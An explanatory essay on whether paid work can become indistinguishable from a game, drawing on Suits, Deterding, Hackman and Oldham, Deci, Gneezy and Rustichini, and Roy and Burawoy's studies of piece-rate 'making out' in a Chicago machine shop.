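# Gamification of work: whether jobs can be made indistinguishable from games, and what that would mean for human agency

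## What would it mean for a job to be indistinguishable from a game?

Gamification of work means adding game elements, such as points, levels, badges, rankings or stories, to a paid job. Employers do it to motivate, train and recruit staff, and they usually hope to make dull tasks a little less dull. But some writers think work could come to resemble play so closely that nobody could tell them apart.

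According to Seb Paquet, "any sufficiently advanced kind of work is indistinguishable from play." The sentence is a variation on a law by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote in 1973, according to the University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law*, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. The essayist Venkatesh Rao, a friend of Paquet's, brought the sentence to a wider audience by posting it online in February 2015 and quoting it in the concluding essay of Ribbonfarm's *Breaking Smart* (2015), a series of twenty essays about software "eating the world".

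Rao argued in *The Playflow Challenge*, a 2019 newsletter, that the prediction will not come true unless somebody invents this kind of work, much as people in the industrial age invented workflows and philosophies to go with them, such as Taylorism (Frederick Taylor's method of cutting work into measured steps). Rao calls this missing invention a "playflow", a way of working that is also a way of playing, and that includes people's attitude as well as their actions and tools.

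Anyone testing Paquet's sentence has to decide what counts as a game, or as play, and whether the worker or an observer is supposed to be unable to tell the job from a game. The sentence leaves both questions open.

### Gamification, games and play

*From Game Design Elements to Gamefulness* (Deterding, Dixon and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard definition of gamification: "the use of game design elements in non-game contexts". This excludes some other things that offices call playful. A table tennis table in the break room doesn't change the work, and a business simulation for trainee managers is a complete game, but people play it away from the job to learn something. Gamification adds game elements to the job itself, creating what researchers writing in The Conversation call a "game layer" on top of the ordinary task. Gamification is harder to distinguish from a plain contest, such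 as a prize for the month's best salesperson. The management scholars Mollick and Rothbard say the difference is in the design, because a gamified job borrows the contexts and mechanisms that make board games, sports and video games immersive.

The lead author soon had doubts about the definition. In a post also titled *From Game Design Elements to Gamefulness*, Deterding (2012) asked what a "game design element" was. Games have goals, but so do business plans and diets, and psychologists studied goal-setting as a source of motivation independently of games. Deterding wrote that if an engineer modeled a ventilation system on the human lung, everyone would still call it ventilation. For Paquet's claim, this means a sales target or a progress bar does not bring a job any closer to being a game merely because games have them too.

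Workplaces used game-like competition long before the word "gamification" appeared. Lenin proposed "socialist competition" as early as 1917, and Soviet factories went on to compete for points, commendations and medals such as the Order of the Red Banner of Labour. The British game developer Nick Pelling reportedly coined "gamification" in 2002, according to Oravec (2015) in *Gamification and multigamification in the workplace*, though traces of the word appear in writing from the 1980s. Deterding (2018), in *Gamification in Management*, described a game as a system with rules for valid actions, a check on whether those actions reach the goal, and feedback. By this definition, every game needs a reliable record of what its players do. Deterding concluded that any tracked behaviour is "a game in waiting", and software now tracks a great deal of work.

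In the tradition Deterding favours, people are playing when they use their abilities on their own initiative, for enjoyment, among people they trust. Play is therefore a way of doing something, whether or not the activity has the structure of a game. A child who makes spoons talk is playing without playing a game, while a professional footballer plays a game as work.

### Suits's definition of a game

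Deterding's formal description is broad enough to fit most modern warehouses. The philosopher Bernard Suits offered a stricter description. He later imagined a Utopia where people have nothing to do but play games.

Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, started from the common view that playing is different from working. He took work to be activity in which a person looks for the most efficient available means to a goal. Golf seems to be the reverse, since anyone who simply wanted a small ball in a hole would put it there by hand rather than hit it with a stick from several hundred yards away. But Suits saw a problem with saying that games are activities in which people choose inefficient means. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole with a club, in as few strokes as possible, and the golfer pursues that goal as efficiently as anyone at work.

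*The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) describes playing a game in terms of four elements. The first is a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, which in golf is the ball being in the cup. Winning is a separate goal that makes sense only within the game. The second element is the means the game permits, here strokes with a club. The third is the rules, which forbid more efficient means such as carrying the ball. The fourth is the attitude of accepting the rules just because without them there would be no golf. Suits called this attitude "lusory", after the Latin word for game. He summarized playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

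A game's rules should make its goal challenging but possible to reach. If a golfer had a ball that homed in on the hole, every shot would be a hole in one and the game would disappear. A race would also stop being a game if runners had to stay on the track but the finish line was somewhere off it.

The attitude is the part most relevant to work. Suits imagined a traveller, Smith, who wants to get from A to C for a concert but may not take the quickest route, through B. Only a rule prevents him, and he wants it removed. Jones wants the rule kept, because he is racing Robinson to get from A to C without going through B. Only Jones is playing a game, although both men travel the same route under the same rule.

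Many workplace rules forbid the quickest way of doing things. Surgeons must scrub before they operate, and warehouse staff may not run. On Suits's account, these rules do not make the work a game, because each has a reason outside the activity, such as preventing infection or collisions. Runners in a race have no such reason to stay off the infield, which is safe to cross.

A job could also be a game, even though an employer wants efficient means and a game has to forbid them, because Suits held that any achievable state of affairs can serve as a game's goal. The game's goal can therefore differ from the employer's. A firm that made its couriers deliver parcels with golf clubs would have a game but would lose its customers. Suppose instead that the goal is to get a cartoon car across a finish line on a screen, and that the car moves only when a worker takes the right item from a shelf. Taking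 the item is an unnecessary obstacle in the game, since a programmer could move the car with a keystroke, but it is a necessary step in filling a customer's order, so the firm loses nothing by the game's inefficiency.

The remaining element is the lusory attitude, accepting the rules for the sake of playing. An employer cannot make workers adopt it, but it is disputed whether players need it for something to be a game. Reiland's *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude* discusses the television series in which people deep in debt play children's games and the organisers shoot the losers. The contestants are clearly playing Red Light/Green Light, though they clearly do not accept its rules for the sake of playing. Reiland concluded that a game is possible as long as *someone* puts its rules in force. Usually the players do this themselves, but a games master can do it for them, as can a teacher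 who sets a closed-book exam. Reiland did not extend this to every pointless order. A gunman who forces someone to clean a car with a toothbrush has not started a game, because nobody can win, but he has started one if he forces two people to race at it.

A picker who joins the cartoon race only because the supervisor insists is not playing a game by Suits's wording, but is playing one under compulsion by Reiland's. The employer's wish for more output doesn't change either result, since a professional golfer also accepts the rules of golf in order to play golf, and plays for money. Reiland's version seems to fit better with how people talk about exams and compulsory matches at school. Others doubt the whole enterprise. Birse (2025), in *Reconstituting Constitutive Rules*, argued that Suits mixed three incompatible kinds of conceptual analysis. Critics of workplace games can ask about freedom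 without first settling whether something is a game.

### Three ways to be indistinguishable

Paquet's sentence can mean at least three things, and a job may live up to one of them and not the others.

A job passes the *test of experience* if doing it feels to the worker like playing a game. Rao takes a similar view, holding that whether something is work or play depends mostly on the intent behind it and little on the visible behaviour. A job passes the *test of activity* if an observer who saw the actions, the rules and the feedback could not tell it from a game. It passes the *test of terms* if people enter it, leave it and lose at it as freely as players do, with no livelihood at stake.

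Warehouse picking nearly meets one of these tests but fails two others. Pickers take the items customers have ordered off the shelves and get them ready for delivery. Suppose a scanner shows which item comes next and counts the picks. Even without added game features, the work has a goal, rules and instant feedback, so it nearly fits Deterding's formal description. An observer would still not take it for a game, because there is nothing to win. It also fails the test of terms, because the picker needs the wage.

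An employer can add a game layer to a job, as Amazon did with Dragon Duel, a fantasy game that its staff play by picking. Somebody who watches the screen sees moves, rivals and a score. The job then passes the test of activity, or comes close, but its terms stay the same. Researchers writing in The Conversation warn that such a layer can hide poor pay, intrusive surveillance and hazardous conditions without changing them. Making the game optional has some value, but a picker who turns it off still has to do the job.

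How a job feels is a separate matter, and an observer is a poor judge of it. Oravec describes a monitor at the Disneyland hotels in Anaheim that displayed each worker's speed as a percentage of the expected pace, in green for those near or above 100% and in red for slower ones. To a visitor it would look much like a scoreboard, but some workers called it the "electronic whip".

Work can also pass one test and fail the other. A volunteer who packs boxes at a food bank on Saturdays can stop whenever she likes and risks nothing by being slow, so the work passes the test of terms, though no one would mistake it for a game. A professional golfer passes the test of activity because golf is a game, but fails the test of terms.

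A chess player who loses can set up the pieces and play again. Oravec notes that people learn from failure if they are allowed to carry on, but that failure at work can end in dismissal. The freedom to lose and try again is probably the hardest part of the test of terms for an employer to copy.

Rao's 2017 newsletter *The Cyberpaleo Ethic and the Spirit of Postcapitalism* gives a reason to doubt that the test of terms is desirable. It argues that necessity is part of what makes an activity interesting. Gambling for high stakes is different from gambling for low stakes even when the play is identical, and hunting, in Rao's phrase, was "play that works". On this view, a job with nothing at stake would turn into a hobby and lose its interest. The argument has some merit, but the gambler chooses the stake and can leave the table, while the picker with rent due did not choose in that sense. The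 test of terms rules out stakes that people cannot refuse but allows the ones they take on by choice.

Deterding would add that the terms of an activity affect how people experience it. When somebody makes play mandatory or attaches serious outside consequences to it, people soon feel that the activity belongs to someone else and stop enjoying it. Rao thinks that play can survive harsh consequences if people mean it as play. Research on motivation supports Deterding, while Rao relies mostly on examples, so the burden of proof is on Rao.

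### Serious work

Rao also asks for more than most enthusiasts for playful work do. He offered a $100 prize for a working playflow. The system had to apply in several domains, at least one of them hard and with serious consequences, and its designer had to have tried it on real people. It had to put them in a playful state and look to spectators like something to encourage. Rao wrote that cooking is too easy a case because it is already rather fun. He wanted to hear about taking out the garbage, firefighting and brain surgery.

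The conditions are hard to meet in surgery. Better outcomes for patients come first, and playful elements belong only if they help to produce them. Even then, Rao expects that a surgical team would have trouble selling a method that handled riskier cases with fewer deaths but looked like clowning around. In a serious field, then, passing the test of activity can count against a job, because patients do not want an operation that an onlooker would take for a game. Surgery also strains the idea of free losing, because the patient usually bears the loss. Medicine and aviation keep their games mostly in training, with dummies and flight simulators, where a mistake does little harm.

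Rao does not promise comfort either. He calls it shallow, and usually cynical, to mask or automate the unpleasant parts of a job and add "fun" to the rest. Children at play get bruises, cry and fight, and he expects playful work to keep its pain too. But the work would become continuously challenging, call for imagination and absorb people. This is a demanding version of the test of experience, and a picker's cartoon car does not obviously meet it, because the picking is no more interesting than before.

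In 2019 Rao expected at least a handful of such cases to appear within a decade, but no great change in his lifetime. His 2026 essay *The Curiously Playable Universe* lists what a domain needs before people can turn it into a game: a situation that one can sum up as a "state", a fairly stable set of moves, the chance to repeat them, feedback on better and worse play, and enough constancy that yesterday's lessons hold tomorrow. Warehouse picking has all of these. People used to have to work out the categories and the scoring by hand, which took a lot of effort. Rao argues that machine learning reduces that effort, because a model can learn to represent a situation that nobody has fully specified, and can approximate a judgement that has no clear score. If he is right, many more jobs could pass the test of activity than could a few years ago, though some would pass it better than others, even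 within one profession. Interpreting medical images has most of what Rao's list requires, whereas caring for a frail patient who has several illnesses, a family and changing views about treatment has very little of it.

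## Why would rules, goals and fast feedback make work better?

A job can meet all of Rao's conditions for becoming a game and still be dull. The argument that game structure would improve it starts from the observation that people put hours of repetitive, usually unpaid effort into games, though many of them would resent similar effort at work.

Jane McGonigal (2011), in *Playing Games Is Hard Work*, described games as hard work that people choose for themselves. The kinds of work she listed include mental work, physical work, teamwork and even busywork, such as swapping coloured jewels in Bejeweled or harvesting virtual crops in FarmVille. In *Games can make a better world* (2014), the transcript of a 2010 talk, McGonigal, a game designer, said that people played World of Warcraft, an online fantasy game, for an average of 22 hours a week, about as long as a half-time job. She credited the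 game's design, which gives players missions at the edge of their ability, constant signs of improvement, plenty of collaborators and an epic story. In her account, paid work usually lacks these things. Somebody else picks the task, it is too hard or too easy, and the worker seldom sees the result.

The 22-hour average excludes people who found World of Warcraft tedious and stopped playing. It shows that some people will do this work without pay, but not whether the same structure would please somebody whose boss assigned it. FarmVille is also an awkward example, because its tasks are neither hard nor varied. If people enjoy it because they chose it, an employer who copies the crops and the progress bar won't reproduce what makes it enjoyable. McGonigal more or less concedes this when she writes that hard work required by someone else does not make people happy in the same way. In *Games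 as Means…and an End* (2017), New America argued that games are fundamentally voluntary and non-productive, and lose both qualities when a firm uses them as a productivity tool.

Few people can choose not to work, though, so it matters whether the other features help people who haven't chosen to take part. Psychologists have studied most of these features separately. To see what each would change, suppose a dozen handlers at an insurance office share a queue of household claims. Software gives each handler the oldest open file. One checks the documents, another values the loss and a third writes the letter. The manager asks everyone to close as many files as they can, and nobody finds out what happened to a file afterwards.

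### Specific and difficult goals

The manager's instruction is the easiest part of a job to change. Goal-setting theory, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed over several decades, holds that people perform better when given specific, difficult goals than when given easy goals or told to do their best. Almost any result can count as somebody's best, but people can tell whether they have met a numerical target.

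Some of the first evidence came from logging. Latham found that loggers given a specific number of trees to cut did better than loggers told only to do their best. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Latham thought the goals "turned an otherwise meaningless task into a game". His explanation was that goals affect what people choose to do and how hard they try, and that a high goal also leads them to look for better methods.

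Who sets the goal may matter too. In Latham's later studies, employees who helped set their goals outperformed those whose managers assigned them. The psychologist Miriam Erez also found that assigned goals worked badly, but other experiments found no difference, so Latham and Erez designed joint experiments to settle the matter. Much of the gap depended on whether the experimenter gave a reason for the goal. People who were curtly assigned a goal did poorly, but those who were given a reason did about as well as people who had helped set theirs.

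Hard targets suit some kinds of work better than others. Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman found that targets tended to hurt the performance of trainees who were just starting to learn an air traffic control simulation, apparently because the targets took attention the trainees needed for learning. So in the claims office, the manager could ask experienced handlers who close 20 files a day to aim for 24, explain where the number came from, and set no target for trainees until they know the work.

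### Feedback and whole tasks

A target is not much use to someone who cannot see the result. Feedback is central to the job characteristics model, the best-known theory of how job design affects motivation. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, proposed that people motivate themselves when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about. For this to happen, the work has to feel meaningful, and the worker has to feel responsible for the outcome and know the results.

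Five features of a job produce these states. Skill variety is the range of abilities the job uses. Task identity is the degree to which the worker completes a whole piece of work with a visible outcome. Task significance is the job's effect on other people. All three make work feel meaningful. Autonomy, meaning freedom over scheduling and procedures, produces responsibility, and feedback produces knowledge of results. Hackman and Oldham combined the five into a "motivating potential score":

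score = (variety + identity + significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

The formula multiplies meaning, autonomy and feedback, so a job with almost no autonomy or almost no feedback scores close to zero however meaningful it is. The three ingredients of meaning can make up for each other, so a job can feel meaningful through variety alone even if it is not very important. Hackman and Oldham noted that many parlor games and puzzles fascinate people because they test the players' skills.

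Suppose the handlers rate their job on each feature from 1 to 7, so the highest possible score is 343. The ratings here are invented, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the queue | Variety | Identity | Significance | Autonomy | Feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Handlers see how each decision turned out | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
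| One handler takes a claim from first report to payment | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Handlers choose the order and the method | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Handlers talk to claimants after payment | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 |

The new target of 24 files does not appear in the table because the model has no term for goals. Points might not appear either, because Hackman and Oldham defined feedback as clear information about performance that comes from doing the work itself. A handler learns something about a decision when the claimant appeals and wins, but from a score of 340 points she may learn only how many files she closed.

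Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. The score had a correlation of 0.48 with employees' internal motivation and 0.58 with their satisfaction with opportunities for growth, but only 0.24 with managers' ratings of their effectiveness, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in those ratings. The two larger correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the same employees described both their jobs and their feelings on one questionnaire, and contented employees may well describe their jobs generously. However, researchers who observed the jobs broadly agreed with the employees' descriptions. Later studies only weakly supported the model's predictions about satisfaction and intrinsic motivation.

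Experiments on single features are more convincing. Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012) reviewed experiments with fundraising callers, some of whom had contact with the people who benefited from the money. In one, callers new to the job won twice as many pledges as a control group in their first week. Callers in the control and alternative treatment groups did not change significantly. That result supports the last row of the table, and it was achieved without a score or prize.

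### Difficulty that matches skill

A handler who has processed 900 burst-pipe claims will probably find the next one boring, even with a target and good feedback. In the 1970s, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi interviewed rock climbers, chess players, dancers and surgeons about the moments when they enjoyed their activity most. They gave similar descriptions of being fully absorbed in a challenge that roughly matched their skill, with clear goals and immediate feedback. Csikszentmihalyi called this flow. People become anxious if the challenge is well above their skill and bored if it is well below. Since skill grows with practice, the challenge has to grow too, which is why video games have levels.

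In the claims office, the software could match files to people's skill instead of handing out the oldest file first. A trainee would get the burst pipes, and a veteran would get the house fire with three insurers and a suspicious cause. This would be a real change to the work, and in principle an easy one. But game designers can create as many monsters of medium difficulty as their players need, whereas an insurer has to take the claims that come in, and if four in five are burst pipes, the veterans will have to handle burst pipes too.

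Flow may already be more common at work than people expect. In a 1989 study, Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre signalled workers at random moments for a week and asked what they were doing and how they felt. Most of the moments of high challenge and high skill came at work, and people felt better at those moments wherever they were. Yet they were less motivated at work than in their leisure time. A job can therefore come close to passing the test of experience while the worker would rather be doing something else.

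### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory offers an explanation of why all these changes might help. According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019), the theory holds that people have three basic psychological needs, and that motivation suffers when an activity frustrates them. Competence is feeling effective and having chances to develop one's abilities. Autonomy is the sense of being the source of one's own behaviour, or of acting on one's own values. Relatedness is feeling connected to other people, caring for them and being cared for in return. Clear goals, good feedback and well-matched difficulty mostly serve competence.

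Autonomy means something slightly different in Deci and Ryan's theory than in Hackman and Oldham's model. A nurse who follows a strict hygiene protocol because she believes in it has little discretion over procedure, but she is autonomous in Deci and Ryan's sense. None of these theories treats rules as motivating in themselves, but clear rules make feedback faster and fairer because workers can see at once whether a move counted. Hackman and Oldham, however, contrast autonomy with reliance on a manual of job procedures, so a rule for every step would lower a job's score. The rules of a game leave players free to choose their moves, and golf would lose its interest if the rules also specified the swing.

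The claims office could meet handlers' need for autonomy by letting them propose their own targets, and their need for relatedness by having pairs work through difficult claims together once a week. A leaderboard fits these needs less easily, because it makes handlers near the top feel competent but makes the rest feel incompetent every day, and it makes colleagues compete with each other.

### Rewards that put people off

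So far the office has no points or prizes. Self-determination theory grew out of experiments that give a reason to be wary of them.

Deci published three such experiments in 1971, when most psychologists thought that rewarding an activity would make people do more of it. In one, 24 participants came to three sessions and assembled blocks into shapes, a puzzle called Soma. During a break in the first session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and Deci secretly recorded how long participants kept working on the puzzles when they could have read magazines instead. In the second session, Deci offered one group a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, that group heard that the money had run out. During that session's break, their time on the puzzles fell further below its first-session level than it did for participants who were never offered money.

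Deci then paid a team of four headline writers at a college newspaper 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the team barely improved and tended to miss more days, while another team of four that had never been paid went on getting faster. But participants who were praised for doing very well at the puzzles kept their interest, while the control group's interest declined. Deci argued that money changes what people see as the reason for their behaviour, so someone who had been solving puzzles out of interest comes to think they are doing it for the dollar. People who are praised learn that they are good at the task, and usually don't feel controlled.

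These are small studies. Ryan and colleagues admit that the first was underpowered and only marginally significant, and their admission carries some weight because Ryan helped build the theory. The wider literature was also contentious. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) recount in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that Cameron and Pierce pooled the available experiments in 1994 and judged the effect minimal, and that Deci's group responded in 1999 with its own pooled analysis, which found serious flaws in Cameron and Pierce's. The two sides disagreed much less about praise, which both found helpful.

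Deci measured what people did after the rewards stopped, but small rewards can also reduce performance while they last, which matters to an employer who never plans to withdraw the points. In *Pay Enough*, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (1998) gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 problems from a test like the GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools. Every student received 60 shekels for turning up. Four groups of 40 then earned nothing, 0.1 shekel (about three US cents), 1 shekel or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The students on 0.1 shekel did worst, significantly worse than those on nothing. The students on 1 and 3 shekels did best, with almost identical results. High-school pupils who collected charity donations door to door also brought in less with a small commission than with none.

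Another 53 students played the employer. Each would receive a shekel for every correct answer by a test-taker, and chose whether to give the test-taker a tenth of it or nothing. The great majority thought paying something would work better than paying nothing, so they were willing to spend money on a worse result.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggested in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) that an offer of money changes how people see the arrangement. Without payment, people do their best because the occasion seems to call for it, but when offered money they weigh it against the effort, and three cents is a small reward. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe the payment rule as a signal to participants about what the activity is for.

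An ordinary salary does not seem to reduce people's interest in their work. In the research that Gneezy and Rustichini reviewed, neither fixed payments nor surprise rewards reduced interest. The harm came when people knew in advance that payment would depend on their performance, as they do in most points schemes that lead to a prize. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (2023) started from the prediction that rewards are more likely to crowd out motivation that is already high. If so, points would do more damage to the motivation of a keen nurse or programmer than to that of someone with little interest in matching invoices all day.

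The effect of points that are worth nothing is less clear. They could act like Deci's praise or like Gneezy and Rustichini's three cents. On Deci's account, it depends on whether workers see the points as information about their performance or as a means of controlling them. A handler who checks her own total in private probably sees it as information, but she will find it hard to keep seeing it that way if her manager brings it up at her annual review.

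### Effort that follows the measure

Rewards can also cause problems even when they work as the employer intended. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 with a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker's time and attention are limited, so the stronger the reward for the measured tasks, the more the worker gives up by working on the others.

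Suppose a claims handler works eight hours a day. If she works carefully, each claim takes 20 minutes, so she closes 24 a day and gets 5% of them wrong. If she works quickly, each takes 10 minutes, so she closes 48 and gets 20% wrong. Each closed claim is worth $10 to the firm, and each mistake eventually costs it $60 in appeals and overpayments. The firm can count closed claims immediately but cannot trace mistakes to a handler.

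Careful work earns the firm 24 × $10 − 1.2 × $60 = $168 a day, while quick work loses it $96 a day (48 × $10 − 9.6 × $60 = −$96). If the handler likes doing the job properly, and would give up $15 a day to do so, she will work carefully on a flat wage.

Now the firm adds a bonus for each closed claim. At 50 cents, she could earn $12 more a day by rushing, which is less than the $15, so she stays careful and the firm gets nothing for the $12 a day it pays in bonuses. At $1, she could earn $24 more, so she rushes. The firm then loses $96 a day on her work and pays $48 in bonuses, which leaves it $312 a day worse off than with no bonus. She starts rushing once the bonus passes 62.5 cents. In this example, any bonus on closed claims leaves the firm worse off than paying none.

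The handler's pride in her work is worth $15 to her throughout, so the result holds whether or not Deci is right about motivation. Points would have the same effect if she cared enough about her rank. Companies that rank staff by how much they use AI tools face the same risk.

The example is extreme because it gives the handler only two ways of working and makes mistakes very expensive. If mistakes were cheap, the bonus would be worth paying. Holmström and Milgrom concluded more generally that an employer who cannot measure an important part of a job may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if the rest is easy to measure. They also suggested putting easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks into another. That conflicts with Hackman and Oldham, who would give one person the whole claim. The firm could instead try to score quality as well as quantity,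 but a rough quality score makes the handler's pay depend partly on luck.

### An incentive layer or a redesigned task

Most of the changes to the claims office altered the job itself, while the bonus only added a reward. Deterding sees the same division in how businesses think about gamification and traces it to two traditions of management.

The tradition Deterding calls choice architecture treats people as rational actors who respond to information and incentives, and a good game as one that provides both effectively. Its advocates argue that points and badges can replace expensive bonuses, that software can track everything, and that designers can borrow tricks such as rewards that decay if players stay away, which exploit people's dislike of losses. Deterding links this tradition to what the management theorist Douglas McGregor called Theory X in 1960, the assumption that workers avoid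 work unless managers monitor and reward them.

In the humanistic tradition, people want to grow, and games are environments designed to provide good experiences. Its counterpart in management theory is McGregor's Theory Y, which assumes that workers are active by nature and look for responsibility. On this view, the manager's job is to find out what the work is like for the people doing it, try changes and discard the ones that fail. A successful change might be as small as a progress bar or as large as a fair promotion system. Deterding cites a large diary study by Teresa Amabile, who found that progress in meaningful work did more than anything else to give employees a good day.

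Deterding prefers the humanistic tradition but thinks choice architecture dominates in practice, because it fits the way most firms already think and vendors can sell it as a software package for solving the problem of motivation. He also suspects that each tradition is self-fulfilling. For example, a firm that treats its staff as strategic players will teach them to get whatever they can out of it. Oravec reports a similar criticism by Conway, who argued that gamification has to transform the task as well as the way an employer evaluates and rewards it.

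The game designer and critic Ian Bogost made the charge more rudely in *Gamification is Bullshit*. He used the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a bullshitter does not care what is true, unlike a liar, who tries to hide the truth. Bogost argued that consultants had invented gamification to sell the appeal of video games to executives in an easy, repeatable form. Games are interesting because players interact with complex systems. Points and levels are incidental to that, but vendors can add points to anything. Gamasutra (2011) summarised a column in which Bogost said that advocates wanted the "easy, certain, boring aspects" of games, and proposed calling the practice "exploitationware".

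Bogost's attack on the consultants' motives does not settle whether points work, since people with bad motives can still sell something useful. Neither Bogost nor Deterding counted how many schemes only add points, though the commercial pressure both describe makes it plausible that most do. In an interview with Marvin Jordan, published as *Ian Bogost*, Bogost made the deeper objection that keeping up a habit for rewards is a fundamentally different activity from the habit itself. That seems too strong, because a golfer who turns professional still plays golf, but it is close to what Deci thought had happened to the people who solved puzzles for a dollar.

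Bogost also admitted that using games seriously would require most businesses to change how they operate. In the claims office, a vendor could install points, ranks and a progress bar within weeks. But giving each handler whole claims would require retraining the people who have only written the letters, and letting handlers choose the order and method of their work would take those decisions away from the manager.

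## What games do workers already invent on the job?

Workers often make a dull job into a game themselves. These work games are distinct from games that the employer installs, and some have nothing to do with the work. The sociologist Donald Roy spent two months in a small group of factory machine operatives who repeated very simple operations through extra-long days, six days a week. His paper "Banana Time" describes how they coped. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) recounts that a worker would steal a banana from a colleague's lunch box and call out "banana time!" to start the break. The theft helped the day pass but did not make the work less dull.

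In other work games, the score is the worker's output, so playing the game and doing the job are the same activity. These games are a better test of Paquet's claim.

### Making out

Roy found the best-known example in the mid-1940s, while working for just under eleven months as a machinist in a Chicago machine shop. He knew manual work better than most academics. Jean-Michel Chapoulie's introduction to *Un sociologue à l'usine* (2006), a French edition of Roy's papers, lists earlier jobs in a hotel, a lumber camp and a tunnel. About thirty years later Michael Burawoy, like Roy a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, took a job in the same factory and compared their experiences in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979).

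The firm paid by the piece. It set an expected output for each job and paid extra for anything above it, but operators who fell short still got a guaranteed minimum wage. Each worker had a personal target, and they called reaching it and earning the bonus "making out". *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) quotes Burawoy as writing that some operators were satisfied with 125% of the expected output, while others were "in a foul mood" unless they reached 140%, the ceiling everyone recognised.

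Suppose the firm expects 160 pieces a shift. An operator who makes 200 is at 125%, and one who makes 224 is at 140%. If a bad batch of metal means he can't make more than 130, he will earn the guaranteed wage whether he makes 130 or 60, so he may as well take it easy, which operators called goldbricking. On a good day he might make 250, hand in 224 and hide the other 26 in a "kitty". If he makes only 198 the next day, he adds the 26 from the kitty and hands in 224 again. According to *Putting Labor Process in Play* (Dee, 2025), skilled operators built up kitties for this purpose.

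Handing in all 250 would be a mistake. Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues explain in *Back to the Shop Floor* (2019) that Roy's workmates expected management to re-time any job that paid too well, after which everyone would have to work harder for the same money. His workmates bluntly told Roy what bonus was acceptable and put pressure on anyone who exceeded it. In a study of two British factories published in 1963, Tom Lupton found that workers called anyone who worked too fast a "job-spoiler".

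Besides making pieces, operators had to get tools from an attendant at the tool crib and wait for truck drivers to bring parts. Those workers were on separate pay scales and gained nothing when an operator made out, so an operator who annoyed the attendant could expect a long wait. Burawoy described the game of making out as a sequence of such stages, and the skill lay in getting through each one quickly.

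### Why they worked so hard

Industrial sociologists had usually asked why workers held back. In the interview *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* (Social Science Bites, 2016), Burawoy recalled that as soon as he arrived at the firm, he wondered instead why people worked so hard for so little reward. Fear did not seem to be the reason, because the firm could not easily fire people and their minimum wage was secure. On his first shift, a colleague told him that "no one pushes you around here".

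Burawoy did not think the extra money explained it either. It took him three or four months to get good enough to have a chance of making out. After that, he wrote, the uncertainty of the game absorbed him and he found himself cooperating with management of his own accord. He also gained company, since few experienced operators would talk to him until he could make out. Roy had also noticed that operators talked constantly about whether they were making money, but he thought they might really have been "communicating game scores". Some worked fast for no economic reason that Roy could see, and operators felt differently about the same job depending on how it paid.

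Money is hard to rule out as a motive, though. A bonus of up to 40% is large, and the pay scale explains nearly everything the operator does in the invented example. Burawoy's best evidence about motives was his own absorption in the game, but as a doctoral student with another career ahead, he may have cared less about the bonus than a colleague with a family. Lupton found that workers aimed for a typical weekly wage that suited their household budget. When Burawoy asked his workmates why they worked so hard, they became furious, because they did not think they were working hard.

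He later worked in a Hungarian machine shop with very similar machinery and piece rates but no guaranteed minimum, where people worked even harder. Insecurity evidently makes people work hard even without a game. With the guarantee, a Chicago operator who failed to make out lost the bonus and a little standing, but he kept his wage, probably kept his job, and could try again the next day. Making out therefore came closer to passing the test of terms than most paid work does, although the operators still needed the wage.

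### Consent or control

As a Marxist, Burawoy believed that workers produce more value than they receive in wages and that the firm keeps the difference. He wanted to know why they cooperated. He concluded that playing the game produced their consent, because nobody can play a game and question its rules at the same time, and the rules of making out came from the firm's piece-rate system. An operator who played accepted that system in practice, whatever he thought of it beforehand. Players also came to share managers' interest in keeping the game going. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the tool crib or the truck driver, so a conflict with management became, as Dee puts it, a conflict directed sideways at other workers.

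The weak step in this argument is the inference from playing to consenting. People who play a game are putting up with its rules for now, but they may not approve of them. Chess players accept the rules during a match but can campaign to change them afterwards, and footballers complain about the offside rule while obeying it.

Burawoy's account also requires the outcome to be uncertain but not hopeless. Casas Gonzalez (2025) observed workers at a German electronics manufacturer between 2017 and 2019 who tried very hard to meet targets that were unachievable in practice, and even organised themselves informally to do it. On Suits's account, an activity with an unreachable goal cannot be a game, so something other than a game was driving the German workers. It may also have driven the workers in Chicago.

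Other writers have seen the same behaviour as a real exercise of control. Castoriadis (1958), in *On the Content of Socialism*, wrote that a labour contract can fix the hourly wage but not how much work goes into an hour. He thought no rational standard could settle that amount, so it depended on the balance of power between workers and management, who had to fight over it again whenever the machines changed. Workers who quietly arranged their bonuses among themselves and produced less than the norm were part of that fight, and he listed them alongside strikers and the workers' councils of Budapest. Tom Lupton also regarded the "fiddle", the British name for these practices, as an effective form of control, because it kept workers' earnings steady from week to week even though their jobs varied widely. Workers sometimes defended such customs fiercely. Pendleton and colleagues mention an engineering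 factory where the whole workforce went on strike immediately after a foreman challenged the custom that semi-skilled workers largely controlled the speed of their machines.

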